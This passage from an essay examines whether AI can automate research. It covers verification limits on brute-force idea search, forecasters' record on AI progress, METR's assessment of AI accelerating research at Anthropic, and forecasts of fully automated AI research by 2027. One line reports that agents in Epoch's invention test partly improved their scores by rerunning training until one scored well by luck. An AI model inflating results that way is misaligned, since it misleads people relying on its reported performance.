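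The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but models tend to repeat themselves when they generate research ideas. A model that keeps returning to one idea gets much less from 220 attempts than the calculation suggests.

The search also depends on a check that rejects bad ideas. Suppose a model produces 1,000 ideas, ten of them good, and the check accepts all the good ones and 5% of the bad. About 60 ideas pass, and 50 of them are bad. If the model produces 10,000 ideas with the same proportion of good ones, about 600 pass, and still only one in six is good. A larger search finds more good ideas, but someone still needs judgement to pick them out. The proof checker Lean avoids this problem because it accepts virtually no false proofs. In Epoch's invention test, by contrast, the agents got some of their improvement by repeating training runs until one scored well by luck.

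Slow checks cause a different problem. One machine can run 220 half-hour attempts in less than five days. If each attempt is a two-year clinical trial, running 220 one after another would take 440 years. Running them all at once would take two years but cost 220 times as much as one trial, and no trial's design could draw on the results of the others.

Researchers can sometimes replace a slow check with a quick one, for example by testing an idea on a small AI model before training a large one. This works only if the result carries over to the large model. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) raises the possibility that much progress in AI depends on methods that work only at larger scales. If so, an AI agent would not find those methods through small experiments, however many it ran.

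### How well forecasters have done

The gaps in mathematics closed sooner than most forecasters expected. A week before Alpöge's announcement, the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was still that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved in about 2035. In July, the forecast had been the 2040s. Mowshowitz says many people on the site don't keep their predictions up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than those dates. Claude gave a 0.05% probability of a proof within a 40-day window.

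The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The general public and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, did worst. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models had reached 94% by September.

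Forecasts of AI progress are sometimes accurate and sometimes too low. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the same forecasters guessed 20 percentage points too low. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) found a more general fault, overconfidence, in forecasts he collected. He asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer, and on one question the ranges were so narrow that at most half could be right.

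Todd's scoring of forecasts is a good reason to expect benchmark scores to rise sooner than forecast. It is a weaker reason to expect the same of research judgement, because a forecast can only be scored if someone measures the result. Revenue is the best evidence that forecasters also underestimate progress outside benchmarks, since customers pay for work they find useful. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July.

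But part of that error may have had little to do with ability. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of their combined revenue rose, the total grew faster, even if neither company's growth rate had changed, so extending the combined trend would have produced too low a forecast.

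The forecasting record should make people less confident that research judgement is many years away. Forecasters who were wrong about the hardest mathematics could easily be wrong about this too. But the record isn't enough to estimate a date, because no one has a series of past scores for research judgement like the one for FrontierMath.

### AI's effect on research at Anthropic

A more direct test of whether AI can do research is whether it speeds up a company that uses it for research. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data.

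The main published measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

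METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and that they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. But they think other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. That fits the blogger nostalgebraist's explanation that Anthropic sped up then because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning.

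Readers can't fully check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public data can also be read in more than one way. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that public models alone could reflect a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that Anthropic's unreleased models count against this reading. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw the chart in several ways and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace also fits quite well. The more of the acceleration a one-time jump explains, the less reason there is to expect the pace to keep rising.

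Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to help researchers to double overall progress. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the redacted parts. The calculation has two steps:

1. **From overall progress to better methods.** Progress comes from larger training runs and from better methods. Suppose each normally contributes one unit a year, making two in total. To get four units without faster growth in compute, researchers have to get three from better methods, so methods must improve three times as fast. If methods normally contribute twice as much as compute, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.
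2. **From better methods to labour.** Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the output is proportional to √(labour × compute). With the same compute, tripling the output takes nine times the labour.

Cotra gets a range of about four to nine after allowing for uncertainty in the first step. Faster progress also uses up the easiest improvements sooner, so the figure today might be about ten. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

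If AI really has multiplied researchers' labour by ten, then by Amdahl's law at most a tenth of their old working time went to tasks that AI has not sped up. The judgement involved in choosing questions and experiments may have taken up very little of that time, or AI may now help with it. Researchers may also have changed how they work, running many experiments where they used to think hard about which one to run. That would be a case of low-effort search replacing judgement in a real laboratory.

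The tenfold figure is fragile, however. If labour accounts for three-quarters of the output in the second step instead of half, tripling the output takes only 4.3 times the labour. The staff reports are weak support, since METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and framing. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

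The index covers what METR calls well-specified tasks. It therefore shows that Anthropic is getting better at such tasks faster while people still choose much of what to work on, but not that AI can make those choices.

### Forecasts that rely on the assessment

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has repeatedly moved its forecasts earlier this year. Its first milestone is an "automated coder", reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

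The change in November was larger. In the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), every author thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down substantially. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

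The new forecast and METR's assessment both rely mainly on the estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, so they are not two independent reasons to expect human-level research soon. If more of that speedup turns out to come from a one-off jump, the forecast loses much of its support. The best human researchers also have good research judgement, so an AI able to replace them would need it too, or a cheap enough substitute.

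Davidson separates two conclusions that people have drawn from METR's work. He now thinks that AI will fully automate AI research much sooner than he had believed. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating without more compute. Each improvement in AI would have to add enough research labour, and that labour would have to produce enough further improvement, even as compute for experiments becomes scarce. Anthropic's doubling rules out this scarcity limiting progress immediately, but it could still do so later.

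### A lag or a lasting limit

Critics can accept the successes in mathematics and still argue that most of the closed gaps were on verifiable tasks. METR's results from November support this argument. In one of its new tasks, models had to design evaluations that METR's researchers could use, and Newsroom America reports that METR's employees did not find a single one useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models have also not beaten Claude Fable 5 on TASTE.

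Yet some research abilities have improved, including running controlled experiments and learning from practice. These gains show that some weaknesses in planning experiments and learning from them were temporary. They don't refute the critics, because in both cases a computer could score the result.

Giving the same test to several generations of models is a good way to distinguish a lag from a lasting limit. METR did this on a small scale, using an unpublished machine learning task with five key insights to find. According to a short online summary titled *METR*, Claude Opus 4.6 found two of them and the later Claude Mythos Preview found four. Mythos Preview still judged the quality of ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. One task is far too little to establish a trend.

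The next step is to plot such scores against the ECI and look at the slope, but scores on small tests of judgement can look flat even while models improve. Suppose models have to choose between two proposals, and a newer model with a much higher ECI is right 10 percentage points more often. With 92 pairs of proposals, the difference between two models' scores typically varies by about 7 points by chance, if their errors are unrelated. A standard statistical test would then detect the improvement only about three times in ten. With 400 pairs, it would detect it about eight times in ten.

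The reason for a rise matters as much as its size.

| Result across model generations | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Judgement rises with the ECI, although no developer trains for it | One ability is behind both, and the gap is a lag |
| Judgement stays flat until a developer trains for it, then rises | Judgement is a separate ability that developers can pay for |
| Scores rise on the old test but not on a new one | Models have learned the test |
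| Judgement stays flat despite serious attempts to train it | Current methods may have a lasting limit |

Even an ability that rises with the ECI may fall further behind the benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from the ECI with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If internal horizons double every four months, as METR's have, real work is about 20 months behind the benchmarks. If they double every eight months, those five doublings take 40 months, and the gap keeps growing in the meantime.

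Naam reports that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolated. That is only a few months of data, and company staff may give their models harder or vaguer jobs as the models improve. But it is a useful warning to forecasters that an ability can improve steadily and still reach human level years after the trend line does.

These comparisons also need people who do the same task with the same time and tools. METR's finding that no AI-designed evaluation was useful would be strong evidence of a gap if most human attempts succeeded, but much weaker evidence if experienced researchers also had to discard nearly all of theirs. Without a human result, forecasters can see that models are improving but not how far they are from human level.

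A lack of improvement so far is weak evidence of a lasting limit. Models showed little benefit from practice at the board game *Earthborne Rangers* until three of them suddenly began to benefit, and Claude failed at the Riemann hypothesis about three months before it helped to prove it. The case for a limit would be much stronger if developers had spent heavily on training research judgement for several generations of models, and the models still chose no better than chance on tests fixed in advance.
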